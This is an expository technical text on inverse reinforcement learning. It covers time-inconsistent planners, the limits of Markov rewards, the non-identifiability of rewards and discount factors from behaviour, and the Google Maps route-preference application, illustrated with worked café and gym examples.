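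Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used models of naive and sophisticated planners to infer what people want. In their example, a naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a place can be tempting up close even if it is worse overall. Both walkers choose by softmax with hyperbolic discount weights, and they decide on a first step by simulating their own later choices. The naive walker assumes it will still apply today's weights when it makes those choices, while the sophisticated walker correctly predicts that the weights will start afresh at each step.

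Evans and colleagues then put a prior on the walker's tastes, beliefs, noise, steepness of discounting and type of planning, and updated them all together with Bayes' rule. From the first walk, they inferred either a lot of noise or a naive walker. A naive walker must value the café more than the doughnuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that they could resist the shop.

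In another test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% (margin of error 7 points) said the walker preferred the café. Both figures are close to even, so the agreement shows at most that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's. It can't show that either set of inferences is correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences.

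The human judges' explanations also depended heavily on context. When 120 people had first seen evidence that the walker liked the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of the detour into the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long route. People who hadn't seen this evidence were more likely to think that the walker didn't know about a closer shop or preferred the farther one.

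### What the behaviour of such people reveals

Suppose an observer has unlimited data and knows the person's discount function, temperature and way of planning. The observer can work out from the softmax probabilities how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the overall level of the values in that state, because adding the same number to every action's value there leaves the probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated people, two rewards lead to the same behaviour if and only if the action values they produce differ by an amount that depends only on the state. By working backwards from the end of the process, we can find a reward that produces any given change of this kind.

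The missing level matters if the observer wants to know what a more consistent version of the person would do. The gym example shows how:

| Reward for | Person A | Person B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |

For B, joining and exercising is worth 14 − 23 + 10 = 1 at the start, the same as for A. After joining, B gets −46 + 15 = −31 from exercising and −30 from going home, so going home is better by 1, again as for A. A and B therefore behave identically if both are naive, both sophisticated or both resolute. Suppose an adviser works out the best plan for each with a constant γ of 0.9. Joining and exercising is then worth 8.9 to A and −3.1 to B, so A should join and B should not, but the adviser can't tell from their behaviour which is which.

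Skalse and Abate show that this problem occurs in nearly every process that must end. If the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some state, and the adviser's γ differs from the person's weight on the next step (0.5 in the example), then every reward has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour but a different best plan. Even when the two weights on the next step agree, the problem still occurs in some environments unless the discount functions also agree at every later delay that can occur. An observer who is wrong about a constant γ faces a related difficulty.

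Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can't adequately determine the preferences of such people. This seems right, but other information could help. The theorems show that a misleading counterpart exists, but not how plausible it is. If the adviser knew that leaving the gym carries no penalty, he or she could rule out B at once. The theorems also assume that the observer knows the discount function and the way of planning, which makes the observer's task easier. Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of planner fits people best.

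### Goals that depend on more than the present state and action

People whose preferences never reverse over time can still have goals that no reward on states and actions captures. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current step. They consider goals described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. A reward captures the goal if the resulting values respect it. For a set of acceptable policies, this means each acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse.

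One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. This could describe a person who spends alternate evenings at home and at a café, drinks tea or coffee each time, and wants variety. Tea at home and coffee at the café is acceptable, as is the reverse, but the same drink in both places is not.

No Markov reward can express this preference. A policy's value is the discounted reward from drinks at home plus the discounted reward from drinks at the café. The two varied policies together include tea and coffee once in each place, as do the two monotonous ones, so both pairs have the same total value. The varied policies therefore can't both be better than both monotonous ones, whatever γ is. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities doesn't help either.

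An observer could easily miss the problem, because someone who drinks tea at home and coffee at the café appears to prefer tea at home. If the café runs out of coffee and the person has to drink tea there, the observer predicts that they will still drink tea at home, but they have coffee at home instead.

Goals that no reward can express aren't rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward captured each set. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and more failed when the acceptable policies were less alike. The test is efficient because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the person takes that action in that state. The goal then becomes a list of linear inequalities, and a standard algorithm either finds a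 reward that satisfies them or shows that none exists.

The other counterexample is less worrying. It involves a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the person never reaches. Both policies lead to the same life, so a model of the person may not need to distinguish between them.

### Which axioms lead to a constant discount

Pitis works in the other direction, deriving a reward and a discount factor from conditions on preferences. He assumes the four usual axioms of expected utility, and that past events don't affect how the person ranks what may follow from the present state. He also assumes that the person ignores differences between policies if those differences could never show up, and that what happens very far in the future makes less and less difference. The remaining axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the person to rank plans for the future the same way just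 before and just after taking an action.

By this axiom, the value of a plan before the action and its expected value afterwards represent the same ranking. Two expected-utility functions for the same ranking can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. So the value of taking action a in state s and then following plan Π is

U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) Σ P(s'|s,a) U(s',Π)

This is Bellman's equation for a given plan, with a discount factor Γ(s,a) that can vary with the state and action. It can exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as the person discounts in the long run.

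Pitis illustrates the difference with a person who walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and who can step down a path but never climb back up. Walking the low path forever is worth 100, staying on the middle path is worth 0, and staying on the high path is worth 50. From the middle path, stepping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, going straight down to the low path is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. With a constant discount factor γ, a step along the middle path must give a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The first is larger for any γ below 1, so staying on the middle path forever would have to be worth more than staying on the high path forever, but the person prefers the high path. Discount factors of 0.5 on the high path, 0.875 on the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere fit all of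 these values.

An observer might never notice the mistake, because the person's best plan is to go down to the low path. Pitis proves that for every γ some reward reproduces the value of the best plan and the value of each first action followed by the best plan. The mistake appears when the best plan is no longer available, for example because a landslide closes the way from the middle path to the low one. With Pitis's varying factors, staying on the high path is worth 50, so a person there stays. The reward fitted with γ = 0.9 makes staying worth −30 and stepping down to the middle path worth −20, so the observer predicts that the person steps down.

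In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) derive a similar equation from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They wanted to find out when Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is true. The hypothesis is that maximising expected total reward covers everything we mean by goals. They add an axiom to the expected-utility axioms, which requires that putting the same first step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the person's preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that these axioms hold if and only if a Markov reward with the discount γ(t) represents the preferences. The standard model also requires γ(t) to be the same number below 1 for every step.

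A discount factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it, so it can't model the variety lover, who wants coffee after tea and tea after coffee. It also can't model hyperbolic discounters, who prefer a reward of ten now to fifteen in two days, but prefer the fifteen when both rewards are delayed by another ten days. Letting the factor vary with the state and action therefore helps to model the cliff walker, but not the variety lover or hyperbolic discounters.

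### Enlarging the state

One reply is that the observer chose the wrong states. If the state includes the last drink as well as the place, a reward of 1 for ordering something different expresses the preference for variety. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the counterexample in 2022 by redefining the state in this way. They give the same remedy for a person who dislikes variation in their total reward. Suppose chance first gives this person 0 or 1, and they then choose between 0 and 1. If they dislike variation enough, they pick the opposite of what they got, so that the total is always 1. This choice depends on the first result, so the state must include it.

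Enlarging the state always works in principle for a person who satisfies the expected-utility axioms. If the state is the whole history, the observer can define the reward for a step as the increase in utility when that step is added to the history, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. This runs into the curse of dimensionality again, since after thirty evenings there are about a billion possible sequences of drinks. Pitis points out that an enlarged state space may even be uncountable. A history also never repeats, so the observer never sees the person choose twice in the same state, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person did would explain any behaviour. Abel and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

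A reward machine is a compromise between remembering nothing and remembering everything. It keeps track of a few facts about the past, and the reward can depend on them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a two-state environment in which reward machines can produce a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't. Another option is to use several rewards at once, so that the variety lover could count cups of tea and cups of coffee separately and insist on some of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards can pick it out, although Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power breaks at least one of their axioms. In both cases the observer has to know which facts or rewards to include.

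Adding the date to the state also lets the reward express the preferences of a resolute hyperbolic discounter. The observer multiplies each reward at step t by d(t)/γ^t, so that discounting by γ restores the original weight d(t). But this doesn't work for the naive gym member. A reward for joining and then going home predicts what they do, but it doesn't capture that they joined because they wanted to exercise. To represent that, the observer needs one ranking for when they join and another for when they go home.

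## How is a reward inferred from behaviour, and how much of it is determined?

Suppose a reward and a constant discount factor γ describe the person. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and γ, watches what the person does, and looks for the reward that best explains it. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in roughly this way.

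The observer has to estimate the person's policy from a limited record, then infer a reward from that policy. More data improves the estimate. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, as long as the person keeps returning to a state, the share of visits on which they take an action converges to that action's probability under the policy. But more data doesn't help the observer infer the reward from the policy, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same policy.

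To predict a person's behaviour in the same environment, an observer needs only the policy. The reward becomes useful when the environment changes, because even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable, as Arora and Doshi note.

### What optimal behaviour reveals

Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Let the reward R(s) depend only on the state. A policy π is then optimal if and only if, in every state s and for every other action a,

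Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) V^π(s') ≥ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s')

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses Bellman's equation to derive the conditions a reward must meet to explain the observed behaviour. The person gets R(s) whatever they do in state s, so it cancels when actions are compared, and the best action is the one that leads to the best next state on average. The action the person chose must therefore lead to a next state whose average value, V^π, is at least as high as for any other action. Since V^π is a discounted sum of rewards, these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which a computer can solve easily.

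In the café example, let x be the reward for being at home and y the reward for being at the café. The person leaves home at once and then stays at the café, so at γ = 0.9, V(C) = 10y and V(H) = x + 9y. In both places the inequality is 10y ≥ x + 9y, which simplifies to y ≥ x. However long the observer watches, they learn only that the café is at least as good as home. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the same ambiguity when someone moves from A to B, since they may like B or dislike A.

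A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities, because all policies are then worth the same and whatever the person does is optimal. So does any other constant reward. If the reward can depend on the action, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for any other action also fits, as Cao and colleagues note.

### Three ways to choose a reward

One response, the maximum-margin method, is to choose the reward under which the person's policy beats other policies by the widest margin. The method usually relies on features, which are measurable aspects of a step, such as the distance travelled. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the observer only has to find the weights.

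Suppose the features in the café example are an evening spent at home and an evening spent at the café, with weights w_H and w_C, and that moving is worth nothing. The observer first computes each policy's discounted feature counts, starting from home. The person who leaves at once has a count of 0 for home and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the café. Someone who never leaves has 10 for home and 0 for the café, and someone who walks back and forth forever has 0 for both. A policy's value is the sum of its counts multiplied by their weights, so leaving at once is worth 9w_C − 10w_H more than never leaving and 9w_C more than walking back and forth.

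The observer then chooses the weights that make the smaller margin as large as possible. Doubling the weights doubles the margins, so the observer must limit the size of the weights, for example by requiring w_H² + w_C² ≤ 1. The best weights are then 0 for home and 1 for the café. When there are too many rival policies to list, the observer can start with a few, choose weights using those, add the best policy under those weights to the list, and repeat.

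These weights predict the right behaviour, but the person's true rewards are 1 and 2, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they get nothing out of an evening at home. The method also works poorly when behaviour is noisy. Rawat and Rust report Ziebart's objection that it assumes the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than any alternative, when real demonstrations are noisy and the features always leave out something the person cared about. If our person sometimes stays at home and sometimes returns from the café, and the observer assumes all these choices are optimal, then the two actions in each place must be equally good, which is possible only if both weights are zero.

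Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, allows for noise in the person's behaviour. The observer puts a prior probability on each possible reward, computes how likely the observed actions would be under each one, and updates by Bayes' rule. Rawat and Rust explain that the likelihood is a softmax of the ordinary Q-values, so the model assumes a Boltzmann-rational person. In realistic problems the observer can't list all the possible rewards, and draws samples from the updated distribution instead.

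For example, suppose the observer knows that σ = 1 and that the café is worth 2, and thinks that home is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1.5. The person would leave home with probability 0.69 if home is worth 1, and 0.57 if it is worth 1.5. If they go out on six evenings out of ten, the probability that home is worth 1.5 rises only from 50% to 54%. If they go out on sixty evenings out of a hundred, it rises to 84%. But if two rewards lead to the same policy, every observation is equally likely under both, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, however much data the observer collects.

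Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL in 2010. Among all policies with the same expected feature counts as the person, the observer chooses the one with the highest discounted entropy, to assume as little as possible beyond those counts. This policy is soft-optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, where the weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. Ziebart's 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment as entropy, which makes the modelled person seek risks when outcomes depend on chance.

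To find the weights, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives a policy.
2. Compute the feature counts that this policy would produce.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the person has more of than the model does, and lower the weight of each feature that the person has less of.

Rawat and Rust show that these are also the steps for maximising the likelihood of the observed actions. Suppose our person is soft-optimal with σ = 1, and the observer starts with both weights at zero. The model then gives each action equal probability every evening, which results in 2.75 discounted evenings at home and 2.25 at the café. The person's totals are 0.82 at home and 7.75 at the café. The first update therefore lowers the weight on home below zero, even though the person likes being there. Later updates correct this as the model's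 predicted time at the café increases. With unlimited data, the weights converge to their true values, 1 for home and 2 for the café.

This result depends on the assumption that moving has zero reward. Without that assumption, infinitely many other rewards would fit the person's behaviour equally well.

### The free value function

For a soft-optimal person we can write down all of these rewards. The choice probabilities satisfy σ log π(a|s) = Q^soft(s,a) − V^soft(s). Replacing Q^soft with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

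R(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal and V is the soft value. Substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equation cancels the discounted next-state values and leaves σ log Σ π(a|s) exp(V(s)/σ) on the right-hand side. This equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to 1, so V solves the equation. Since the equation has only one solution, V is the soft value.

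A policy also contains too few numbers to determine a reward. A reward consists of |S||A| numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state. The café example has four rewards, but its policy has only two independent numbers, the probability of leaving home and the probability of staying at the café. Setting V to zero gives the reward σ log π(a|s), so a reward can be found to fit any policy π that takes every action with positive probability.

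The count assumes that the observer knows σ. If we double σ and every reward, the policy doesn't change, so an observer who doesn't know σ can't determine the scale of the rewards either.

The observer learns more from a person who makes noisy choices than from one who is always right. If the person always leaves home, the observer learns only that going is better than staying, but if the person leaves 59% of the time, the observer also learns that it is better by 0.35. The same applies to a Boltzmann-rational person. All this extra information comes from the assumed link between values and probabilities, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

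### Potential shaping and next-state redistribution

Ng, Harada and Russell had described much the same freedom in 1999, when they were looking for ways to change a reward without changing the best policy. In potential shaping, we choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a whole life that starts in s_0, the additions come to

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + …

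Everything cancels except −Φ(s_0), which the person can't influence. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy and every action in a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s). The gaps between action values stay the same, so an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal person behaves as before. In the inversion formula, shaping replaces V with V − Φ.

Let Φ be 0 at home and 10 at the café. At γ = 0.9, the reward changes by 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going out, 9 − 10 = −1 for staying at the café, and −10 for returning home.

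| Action | Original reward | Original Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 1 | 17.2 | 1 | 17.2 |
| Go to the café | 0 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Stay at the café | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Return home | 0 | 16.2 | −10 | 6.2 |

Going is still better than staying at home by 0.8, and staying at the café still better than returning by 3.8. But under one reward, the person likes the café twice as much as home and doesn't care about the walk. Under the other, the person likes both places equally, loves walking to the café and hates walking back. We can't distinguish these two people from any record of what they do in this environment with this γ.

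Adding the same number to every reward is a special case. If Φ is −50 everywhere, every reward rises by 5. The observer therefore can't tell whether someone's life is pleasant or miserable overall, only which parts are better than others.

Next-state redistribution is a separate source of ambiguity when the reward R(s,a,s') may depend on the next state. It changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps their average the same. If tables at the café are free half the time, for example, changing the rewards from 4 with a table and 0 without one to 10 and −6 leaves the average at 2 and the behaviour unchanged. Outcomes that never happen don't affect the average. In our original example, a person who sets out always arrives, so the reward for setting out and ending up back at home could be any number.

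If two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy, then by the inversion formula their averages over next states differ only by potential shaping. Any remaining difference is next-state redistribution, so these two operations account for all of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues work with rewards that depend only on the state and action, so redistribution does not apply. Skalse and Abate argue that this restriction hides structure that becomes important when the transition probabilities change.

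### Filling in the missing numbers

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by choosing an anchor action in each state and assuming that they know its reward. This supplies exactly the |S| missing numbers. If the anchor action a_0 has reward g(s), the inversion formula becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = g(s) − σ log π(a_0|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a_0) V(s')

This equation has a single solution because it has the same form as the equation for the value of a fixed policy, which here is to always take the anchor action.

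In the café example, suppose the observer correctly assumes that moving is worth 0. The soft-optimal person leaves home with probability 0.587 and returns from the café with probability 0.034, so V(H) = 0.53 + 0.9V(C) and V(C) = 3.39 + 0.9V(H). Solving these equations gives V(H) = 18.84 and V(C) = 20.34. The formula then gives the true rewards of 1 for an evening at home and 2 for an evening at the café.

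But an observer could just as easily assume that staying put has a reward of 0 in both places, since it involves doing nothing. From the same data, they would then infer a reward of 8 for walking to the café and −11 for walking home. These rewards would still fit the data perfectly, so the observer couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

A reward inferred with the wrong anchor can still be used to compare policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward that fits the policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and γ stay the same. Starting from home, leaving at once is worth 18 and never leaving is worth 10, a difference of 8. With the wrong anchor, the values are 8 and 0, so the difference is still 8.

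But predictions about a changed environment can be badly wrong. Suppose the café closes for good, and anyone who sets out ends up back at home. The person would then stay in with probability 0.73, because an evening at home is worth 1 and the walk is worth 0. An observer who used the wrong anchor would expect the person to set out almost every evening for the pleasure of the walk.

How much we should trust an anchor therefore depends on why the observer chose it. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read fiction in instalments. The anchor there is the choice to stop reading, which has a reward of 0 and is followed by no further episodes. This seems more reasonable than setting the reward for staying at home to 0, because people who stop reading leave the process. But it still assumes that the other things they could do with their time are as attractive at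 one point in the story as at any other.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also generalises the anchor. The observer chooses weights μ(a|s) for the actions in each state and fixes the weighted average of their rewards:

Σ μ(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

This is called an affine normalisation. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, while equal weights and g = 0 make the rewards in each state add up to zero. For any choice of μ and g, exactly one reward fits the policy. All of the following rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour in the café example:

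| Assumption | Stay at home | Go to the café | Stay at the café | Return home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving is worth 0 (true) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −11 |
| Rewards in each place add up to 0 | 0.275 | −0.275 | 1.225 | −1.225 |

To compute the reward, the observer first estimates the policy π by classification, predicting the action from the state. The observer then uses regression to find what the action values would be under μ if the reward were σ log π(a|s) − g(s). The inferred reward for an action is g(s) plus that action's value minus the μ-weighted average of the action values in that state.

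One advantage of the new method is that the observer doesn't have to rely on a rare action. Our person returns from the café on only about 3% of evenings, and the anchor calculation uses the logarithm of that frequency. Even an observer who knows the behaviour at home exactly would infer a reward of 2.29 for an evening at the café after seeing 2 returns in 100 evenings, but 1.78 after seeing 5. In the paper's experiments, the new method was more stable than an earlier anchor-based method when the anchor action was rare or there were many actions.

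Another advantage is that g can sometimes be measured instead of assumed. In medicine, μ could be the mix of treatments that doctors currently give, and g the average outcome for each kind of patient. Hospital records may contain these averages even if they don't show which treatment each patient received. However, the recorded outcome still has to be what the doctors were trying to achieve.

None of these normalisations can correct a wrong model of behaviour. As the same paper notes, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If the person acts out of habit, the method still returns a single reward that fits their behaviour perfectly, but that reward may have little to do with what they want.

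### Restricting the form of the reward

The observer can assume that the whole reward depends on a few parameters, as in the feature-based methods, instead of fixing the reward of particular actions. If there are fewer parameters than the |S|(|A| − 1) numbers in the policy, the data can contradict the assumption, which is an advantage over anchors. For example, if the reward depended only on the place, a soft-optimal person would go to the café from home with the same probability as they would stay at the café, because both actions lead to the café. The observed probabilities are 0.59 and 0.97, so the observer can reject the assumption.

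Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour. They study processes with a deadline, in which the reward may change over time, and take the simplest reward to be either the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features. To minimise the number of changes, their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, keeping each reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. Choosing the reward that changes least often is sensible if people's tastes are stable, but the proof doesn't show that they are. If someone's tastes drift a little every day, but a reward that changes only occasionally also fits their behaviour, the algorithm will infer occasional changes instead of gradual drift.

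### Reporting every compatible reward

The observer can also keep every reward compatible with the demonstrations. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that IRL should compute this set, called the feasible reward set, and leave the choice among its members for later. This seems the most honest approach, but the set is often too large to be useful. If the person acts optimally, it always includes the constant rewards, under which all behaviour is equally good.

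People who perform badly can help narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For each one, the observer declares a limit on how far the value of their policy falls short of the best possible value. A reward stays in the set if every demonstrator stays within their limit under that reward. They scale the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, and multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that a shortfall is always between 0 and 1.

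Suppose the observer knows that moving is worth 0. Then home is worth h and the café 1 − h, and the true h is 1/3. In the scaled units, leaving home at once is worth 0.9(1 − h) and never leaving is worth h. If an optimal person leaves at once, the observer can infer that h is at most 0.47, but it could still be 0. Now suppose the observer sees someone who never leaves, and knows that this is at most 0.3 worse for them than leaving at once. Then 0.9(1 − h) − h can't exceed 0.3, so h is at least 0.32, which rules out h = 0.

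The observer can also learn from people who aren't optimal. If someone with a declared limit of 0.1 waits one evening before leaving, h is at most 0.53. Kim and colleagues prove that the set never grows when the observer adds a demonstrator, and that with varied enough demonstrators it can come close to the set an optimal person would have given, even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which methods based on maximum entropy or on rankings of the demonstrators keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

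These guarantees depend on the declared limits being correct. If the observer declares that never leaving loses at most 0.2, when it really loses 0.27, h has to be at least 0.37, and the set no longer contains the true reward. It is hard to see how an observer could be confident about such limits in general, because the loss from a mistake depends on the reward they are trying to find. A cautious observer can declare looser limits, but this makes the set larger. Without the assumption that moving is worth nothing, the constant reward also stays in the set whatever the limits are, so Kim and colleagues still need further criteria to choose a useful reward.

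### Inferring travellers' preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues, uses the routes travellers take to infer what they want. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. Rawat and Rust report that the model has 360 million parameters and the data cover 110 million trips.

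Barnes and colleagues define the process as deterministic and undiscounted, with a reward of zero or less for each move and a destination where the traveller stays forever with zero reward. They can leave out discounting because the trip ends. The project is good evidence that IRL can work on a very large scale, but it doesn't test the discounted model, and we can't learn from it how patient travellers are.

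The algorithm combines the three approaches described above. It models the traveller as making noisy, soft-optimal choices for the first H steps and then following the best route exactly. With H = 0 this is a maximum-margin method, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy IRL. A small H saves computation, because finding the single best route takes much less work than computing probabilities for all routes.

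Barnes and colleagues measured how often the model's predicted route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share rose from about 43% with a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties to about 50% with the inferred reward, a relative improvement that they report as 15.9%. They report a relative improvement of 24.1% for two-wheelers, but had no global data for them. For driving, overlap between the predicted and actual routes improved less, from 69% to 72%.

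The form of the reward seems to have mattered more than the choice between the probabilistic methods. In a smaller set of cities, Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL both matched about 45% of drives with a simple linear reward, while the maximum-margin method matched 42%. With the most flexible reward, Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL both matched about 50%, and the new algorithm was only 0.2 percentage points better than maximum entropy.

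The trips come from people who were using the app's navigation, so many of them were presumably following a route it had suggested. The preferences the model learned would then partly reflect the app's old recommendations as well as the users' own tastes.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same routes, but this matters little when the goal is to recommend routes. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate someone, where the inferred reward only has to lead to good behaviour, and using it to understand them, where the reward has to be right. Recommending routes is closer to imitation. A learned reward is still more practical here than a learned policy, because a policy would need separate probabilities for every destination. With a reward, the app can store one number for each turn and search for the best route.

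The ambiguity matters if we want to know what travellers like. Suppose we add a small bonus for every metre a road climbs and an equal penalty for every metre it descends. This is potential shaping with γ = 1 and Φ proportional to altitude. The total change over a trip depends only on the altitudes of its two ends, so it is the same for every route between them. The best route therefore stays the same for every origin and destination. An observer can't tell from any number of trips whether travellers enjoy climbing as much as they dislike descending, or don't care about either.

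## Can the person's discount factor be inferred as well?

So far the observer has known γ and looked only for the reward. An observer who knows neither can't infer γ from behaviour in a single environment without assuming something about the reward, however long the record is. Suppose a person is soft-optimal with σ = 1 and their policy π gives every action positive probability. As we saw, the reward log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') fits this policy for any function V. If V is zero in every state, γ drops out, so the reward log π(a|s) fits the policy at every γ, including 0. Under this reward every state has the same value, so the person's choices don't depend on how much they discount the future.

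The other two rules of behaviour have the same problem. For a Boltzmann-rational person, we can set the reward to log π(a|s) minus its largest value in each state, so that the best action in every state is worth 0 at every γ. For an optimal person, a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else explains their behaviour at every γ.

These rewards look contrived, and an observer might hope to rule them out by fixing the reward of one action in each state. It doesn't help. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace the negative result to Rust in 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. In Magnac and Thesmar's version, exactly one reward fits the behaviour for each γ once the anchor rewards are fixed. Suppose the soft-optimal person in the café example goes out on 59% of evenings at home and stays on 97% of evenings at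 the café, and the observer correctly assumes that moving is worth 0. All of these combinations fit perfectly:

| γ | Evening at home | Evening at the café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.35 | 3.35 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 (true) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.93 |

In the first row, the person lives for the moment and would rather walk than sit at home. In the fourth, they like being at home but give it up for something better later. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) find by counting equations and unknowns that the observer needs at least one more restriction than there are states. The café example has two states, and the rewards for the two walks supply two restrictions. With a third, such as knowing that an evening at home is worth 1, the observer could identify the true row.

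### If the observer knows the reward

Now suppose the observer knows all four rewards, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with unknown γ and σ. The log-odds of one action against another, meaning the log of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the gap in value divided by σ. For γ of at least 0.5, the gap at home is 2γ − 1. At the café, staying is worth 2/(1 − γ). Someone who returns home plans to come straight back, so returning is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ), and the gap is 2(1 + γ). This gives

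log-odds of going from home = (2γ − 1)/σ

log-odds of staying at the café = 2(1 + γ)/σ

If the person goes out on 69% of the evenings when they are at home and stays on 97.8% of the evenings when they are at the café, the log-odds are 0.8 and 3.8. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 3/σ = 3, so σ = 1. The first equation then becomes 2γ − 1 = 0.8, so γ = 0.9. The observer needs data from both places, because γ = 0.7 with σ = 0.5 would also give log-odds of 0.8 at home.

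In practice the estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose the observer knows the log-odds at home exactly but has seen only 100 evenings at the café. One return in those 100 evenings would give γ = 0.82, and three would give 0.95. Four would give a γ slightly above 1, which the model doesn't allow.

The estimate also depends on the rule of behaviour the observer assumes. A soft-optimal person with the same rewards, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1 has log-odds of 0.35 and 3.35. An observer who took this person to be Boltzmann-rational would infer the correct σ but a γ of 0.68, and could not detect the mistake from the data.

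### If two rewards are equal

Observers rarely know the whole reward. Abbring and Daljord study a weaker assumption, called an exclusion restriction, in which two choices, or one choice in two states, bring the same reward now but have different consequences later. A person who responds to that difference must care about the future.

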